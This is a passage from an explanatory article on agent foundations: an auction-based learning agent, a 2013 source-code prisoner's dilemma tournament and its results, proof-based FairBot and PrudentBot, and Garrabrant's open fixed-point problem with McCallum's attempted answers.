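The theory requires that the agent's estimates not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. It also requires the agent to test any hypothesis whose promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's own estimates. The agent must follow the hypothesis's recommendations infinitely often, and it can reject the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promised rewards by a total that grows without limit.

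In the choice between five and ten dollars, one hypothesis recommends taking the ten and promises a reward of 1. The promise holds whenever the agent tests it, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent must estimate its reward to be at least 1, and since it may not overestimate on average, it has to take the ten almost every time. The rich trader has no counterpart here, because a low estimate for an untested action does not count against a promise.

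Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. This solves the same problem as Mennen's schedule in much the same way. Each hypothesis receives an infinite amount in total, so poor results can never permanently exclude it, while the total allowance per round tends to zero. The auction can also be just as slow. Using only its allowance, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10^21 rounds before it can bid 0.5. The agent must again use more computation than the hypotheses it tests, since otherwise one of them could predict its choice, recommend something else, promise the maximum reward and never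 be tested.

Oesterheld and colleagues could also have met the need for tests with random exploration, but they did not want to require it. In one of their examples, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first gets 3/4, and one that always takes the second gets 1/4. But the standard measure of regret, which compares the agent's reward with that of the best option available at the time, is 1/4 for the first agent and zero for the second. An agent that randomised to minimise regret would therefore get the lowest possible reward. Their own agents learn to take only one box in Newcomb's problem, because they judge a policy by what they receive when they follow it.

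The theory does not replace logical induction, because it assigns no coherent probabilities to mathematical sentences. Whether a modified version could do so is an open question. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that a logical inductor with random or pseudorandom exploration could be used to build one of their agents. The theory also does not deal with irreversible actions. Its agents aim for the best reward in the current round whatever happens later, so an agent has to try a fatal action if a hypothesis recommends it and keeps predicting a high enough reward.

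## Agents that take other agents as input

Mennen has also worked on two cases where an agent can inspect how another agent works. One was a tournament of program games, in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code. The other was Garrabrant's open problem of whether a space of agents can contain every possible way of responding to its own members.

### The rules of the 2013 tournament

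Two years before Mennen's tournament, another LessWrong user had organised a prisoner's dilemma contest with repeated rounds, in which programs could use an opponent's earlier moves to predict its behaviour. In Mennen's version each pair of programs met only once, so the only information a program had about its opponent was the opponent's source code. Entrants wrote in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp, and each program had ten seconds to return C (cooperate) or D (defect). A crash, a time-out or any other answer counted as "other". The table gives the row player's points first.

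| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects | Opponent returns "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Other** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A program that fails to answer scores as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scores as if the program had defected. Defecting always earns one point more than failing to answer. Mennen chose these payoffs so that nobody would gain by failing to halt or by tricking an opponent into it.

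One participant pointed out that a player could improve its chance of first place by making the opponent time out. If both programs were going to defect anyway, the player would still get 1 point, but the opponent would get 0 instead of 1. Mennen agreed but expected the effect to be small if there were many entries.

Programs could not read files, so one that needed its own source code had to be a quine, a program that reproduces its own text. Some participants asked Mennen to supply each program with its own source instead. Another pointed out that this would undermine a useful test of honesty. A player can make two disguised copies of an opponent, which behave identically but have different text, and run them against each other. If the copies defect, the opponent probably cooperates only with programs whose text matches its own. A program that received its own source could detect the disguise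 and behave better during the test. Mennen kept the rule, and also limited each person to one entry and banned shared code. These two restrictions stopped groups from submitting many copies of a program that cooperates only with itself.

The announcement included a sample entry:

```
(lambda (x)
  (if (eq? ((eval x) '(lambda (y) 'C)) 'C)
      'C
      'D))
```

The first line defines a function whose input, x, is the opponent's source code. The second line uses `(eval x)` to turn that text into a working program, then runs it against `(lambda (y) 'C)`, a program that ignores its input and cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in this trial, the third line returns C. Otherwise, the fourth returns D.

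Two copies of the sample cooperate with each other, and the trial ends quickly because the unconditional cooperator does not simulate anything. But the trial does not reliably predict how the opponent will treat the sample. An opponent can pass the trial by cooperating with the unconditional cooperator and still defect against everyone else. An opponent that sensibly exploits unconditional cooperators fails the trial, even if it would have cooperated with the sample.

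### Random programs at the top

Mennen received 21 entries, so each program played 20 games. According to Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponent's source code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, was biased towards defecting. It scored one point less than it would have from 20 games of mutual cooperation.

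Chance had a large effect on these scores. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. Sy's program defected with probability 80 per cent, but it defected in 19 of its 20 games. The chance of it defecting at least that often was about 7 per cent. A participant reran the tournament 100 times and published the average scores, in which the three cooperators were within 0.06 points of one another.

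| Entrant | 2013 score | Mean of 100 reruns | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.08 | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.15 | Was meant to imitate its opponent, but defected in every 2013 game |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 34.95 | Defected at random 80 per cent of the time |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.48 | Chose at random with equal chances |
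| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.03 | Chose at random with equal chances |

The two evenly random programs fell to sixth and seventh place, so their success was mostly luck. Sy's program dropped from first place to third, behind two programs that defected even more often. Defecting scored well because much of the field cooperated with defectors. If selbram's program also defected throughout the reruns, its average implies about eight of its 20 opponents cooperated with it. A participant checked the programs that had cooperated with it in 2013 and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector.

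Quinn's program used the gap in the payoffs. If an opponent simulated it twice against anything other than an unconditional cooperator, the simulations took 18 seconds and the opponent timed out. Quinn expected such opponents to defect anyway and wanted them to lose a point. The program would also have passed the trial in Mennen's sample entry and then defected.

One commenter blamed the results on many people submitting very simple programs, while those who worked hard planned for opponents as elaborate as their own programs and neglected the simple ones. An entrant replied that this was partly deliberate, since some tricks meant for complex opponents made it harder to exploit simple ones. Entrants also had trouble with the language. One cut most of the features from a program at the last minute because of bugs. Another noticed that a program cooperated with a defector and defected against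 itself, but submitted it unchanged. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about whether reading source code helps, though it shows that an elaborate program can lose to a crude one if its author misjudges what others will submit.

### Cooperation by proof

The programs of LaVictoire and colleagues play the same game by searching for proofs about their opponents. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, no opponent can defect against a cooperating FairBot.

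The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots play each other, because each one's choice depends on the other's, and both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent. Löb's theorem settles the question. It states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

1. If P has a proof, FairBot's search will find it, and FairBot will cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
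2. Step 1 uses only FairBot's source code, so Peano arithmetic can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P. The search finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument still works if two people write their FairBots differently, whereas programs that compare source code would then not recognise each other as partners.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so it scores one point less each time than it would by defecting. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second condition. It cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. For the second proof it may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without this assumption it could not prove that FairBot defects against a defector, because an inconsistent Peano arithmetic would prove that the defector cooperates,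 and FairBot would then cooperate too. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against unconditional cooperators.

Simulating an opponent was much easier for the entrants than proving something about it. In Scheme, simulation takes a single `eval`, while a proof would have required a formal description of the language and a theorem prover that could finish within ten seconds. The description would also have had to cover clocks, parallel threads and random numbers, which entrants were allowed to use but the proof-based models leave out. Against these entries, PrudentBot would probably have behaved much like selbram's program, since few of them would have met both of PrudentBot's conditions.

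Two programs that simulate each other may never finish. Mennen's sample avoids this by using a fixed test opponent, and several entrants used timers to abandon simulations that took too long. One participant suggested using randomness. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the simulations nest about 100 deep on average before one of them cooperates outright. Each level above copies that choice, so both programs cooperate in the real game if they have enough time. Against a program that always defects, such a program cooperates only 1 per cent of the time.

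Within a year another LessWrong user ran a follow-up in Haskell, with matches of 100 rounds and programs that could simulate their opponents. Simulations of later rounds could stop at the match's known last round. Programs that simulated the remaining rounds, and cooperated unless they could defect without punishment, did very well. This contest also rewarded rank, so some programs gave up points to make a rival lose more.

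### Garrabrant's fixed-point problem

Proof-based programs either cooperate or defect. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked a related question about agents that choose with probabilities. Suppose an agent observes one other agent and nothing else, then chooses between actions A and B. Its policy gives the probability that it takes A for each agent it might observe. Garrabrant asked whether there is a space X of agents, with a continuous map from agents to policies, such that every continuous policy belongs to at least one agent in X. He named Mennen among eleven people whose conversations had contributed to the post.

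Mathematically, the question is whether some topological space X has a continuous surjection onto the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. A topological space is a set with a notion of closeness, and a surjection is a map that reaches everything in its target. Garrabrant wanted the map to be continuous so that a small change in an agent would change its policy only slightly, and surjective so that no continuous way of responding to other agents would be missing. One commenter objected that continuity excludes some good play. In matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice, the best response switches abruptly as the opponent's chance of playing heads passes 50 per cent.

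If such a space exists, an argument by the mathematician William Lawvere produces fixed points. Let h(x, y) be the probability that agent x takes A when it observes y, and let g be any continuous function from [0,1] to itself. Consider the policy of taking A with probability g(h(y, y)) on observing y, where h(y, y) is the probability that y takes A when it observes itself. This policy is continuous, so it belongs to some agent a, and h(a, y) = g(h(y, y)) for every y. When a observes itself, this becomes h(a, a) = g(h(a, a)), so g leaves h(a, a) unchanged. For example, if g(p) = 1 − p, agent a does the opposite of what the agent it observes would do when facing itself. When a observes itself, it must therefore take A with probability one half.

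If agents could choose only with certainty, the same argument would give a contradiction, because a function that swaps A and B has no fixed point. Cantor used essentially this argument to show that no set can be matched one-to-one with its subsets. The argument does not rule out Garrabrant's space, because every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point anyway, by Brouwer's theorem. Garrabrant was also interested in the link between Lawvere's theorem and Brouwer's. Löb's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem follow from Lawvere's argument, while Nash equilibria and logical inductors rely on Brouwer's theorem. If a suitable space existed, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's.

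Garrabrant first asked for a map that is also one-to-one and has a continuous inverse, but Eisenstat proved that none exists. Such a map would provide a continuous way to pick a fixed point for every g, which is impossible. For example, if g adds a small amount t to its input and cuts off the result at 0 and 1, its only fixed point is 1 when t is positive and 0 when t is negative, so the fixed point jumps as t passes through zero.

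*The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes a stronger version of the map, which would have to agree somewhere with every continuous map from agents to policies. One such map sends each agent B to the policy "treat every agent A as A treats B". Some agent's policy would therefore agree with this map, and that agent would treat every opponent exactly as the opponent treats it. The proof-based FairBot is less fair, since it defects against an opponent that cooperates if it cannot prove that the opponent will. There would also be an "UnfairBot" that cooperates with probability 1 − p when its opponent cooperates with probability p. If UnfairBot met the fair agent, both would cooperate with probability one half. Garrabrant noted that reflective oracles, a different model of agents that reason about each other, already allow a fair agent.

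### Partial answers and Mennen's objections

In the thread under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, David Simmons proved that several natural kinds of space cannot work. One result concerns uniformly continuous policies on spaces with a measure of distance, where the input precision a policy needs depends only on the output precision wanted. Given any candidate map, Simmons constructed a policy that needs more precision than the map can supply. He also used a counting argument to show that an agent needs a much longer description than the part of its opponent that it reads. For example, a policy that makes a yes-or-no choice from the first 10 bits of another agent's description must cover 1,024 possible observations, so specifying it takes 1,024 bits.

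A compact space cannot work either. A space is compact, roughly, if finitely many small regions are always enough to cover it, and continuous maps preserve compactness. The space of all continuous policies on an infinite compact space is not compact, because policies can vary arbitrarily sharply. In 2019 another contributor extended this kind of argument to all manifolds, such as lines, surfaces and their higher-dimensional versions.

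Rupert McCallum thought he had found a space that did work. *All of Rupert's Comments + Replies* contains both his claim and its correction. His agents were strings of bits whose length is the first uncountable ordinal, which means their positions can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. McCallum later withdrew the claim and thanked Mennen for pointing out that the construction used two different notions of closeness. Under the finer notion, a small neighbourhood of a string can fix a countably infinite initial stretch of its bits, while under the coarser one it can fix only finitely many bits. McCallum's map from agents to policies was continuous when agents had the finer notion, but it reached only policies that were continuous when the observed agents had the coarser one.

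Lawvere's argument needs a single notion of continuity, because it uses the same agent as both the observer and the observed. But the fine and coarse senses of continuity differ. For example, a policy that takes A exactly when the first infinite sequence of bits is all zeros is continuous in the fine sense but not in the coarse sense. The policy g(h(y, y)) might also be continuous only in the fine sense, in which case McCallum's map is not guaranteed to reach it and the argument fails.

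McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, kept the two notions of continuity and added a condition to make policies of this kind continuous in the coarse sense too. As stated, the condition appears too strong, because it would make the map from agents to policies itself continuous in the coarse sense. The space of strings is compact under that notion, so the map could not reach every policy.

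Mennen's other objection concerned an application to agents with limited computing time, which McCallum described in the post *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*. The application used strings of length α, the smallest ordinal with no polynomial-time well-ordering. A well-ordering is an ordering in which every non-empty subset has a first member, and ordinals measure the lengths of such orderings. McCallum guessed that α was ω², the length of infinitely many infinite sequences placed end to end. Mennen proved that α is the Church–Kleene ordinal, the smallest one with no computable well-ordering. The limit on computing time therefore made no difference to α, and Mennen called McCallum's claim about it vacuous.

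The proof takes any computable ordering and pairs each number n with g(n), the longest time a program needs to compare n with any number up to n. The input contains g(n) written out as g(n) symbols, so even a slow comparison is fast relative to the length of its input. Pairs with the wrong time go at the front in their usual order, which does not change the total length if the original ordering was at least ω² long. McCallum corrected the post and conceded that this might make his remarks on computational complexity less interesting.

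This objection did not affect the preprint's main claim, which is that standard set theory proves the answer to Garrabrant's question is no. McCallum argues that Lawvere's proof is constructive, so a suitable map would provide fixed points even in a model of a weak set of axioms called RCA₀. He then says that some continuous function from [0,1] to itself has no fixed point in such a model. The proof appears to fail at this step, because no such function can exist. Brouwer's theorem in one dimension follows from the intermediate value theorem, which is provable in RCA₀, although the two-dimensional version needs stronger axioms. Unless someone has repaired the proof, Garrabrant's question remains open for general topological spaces.
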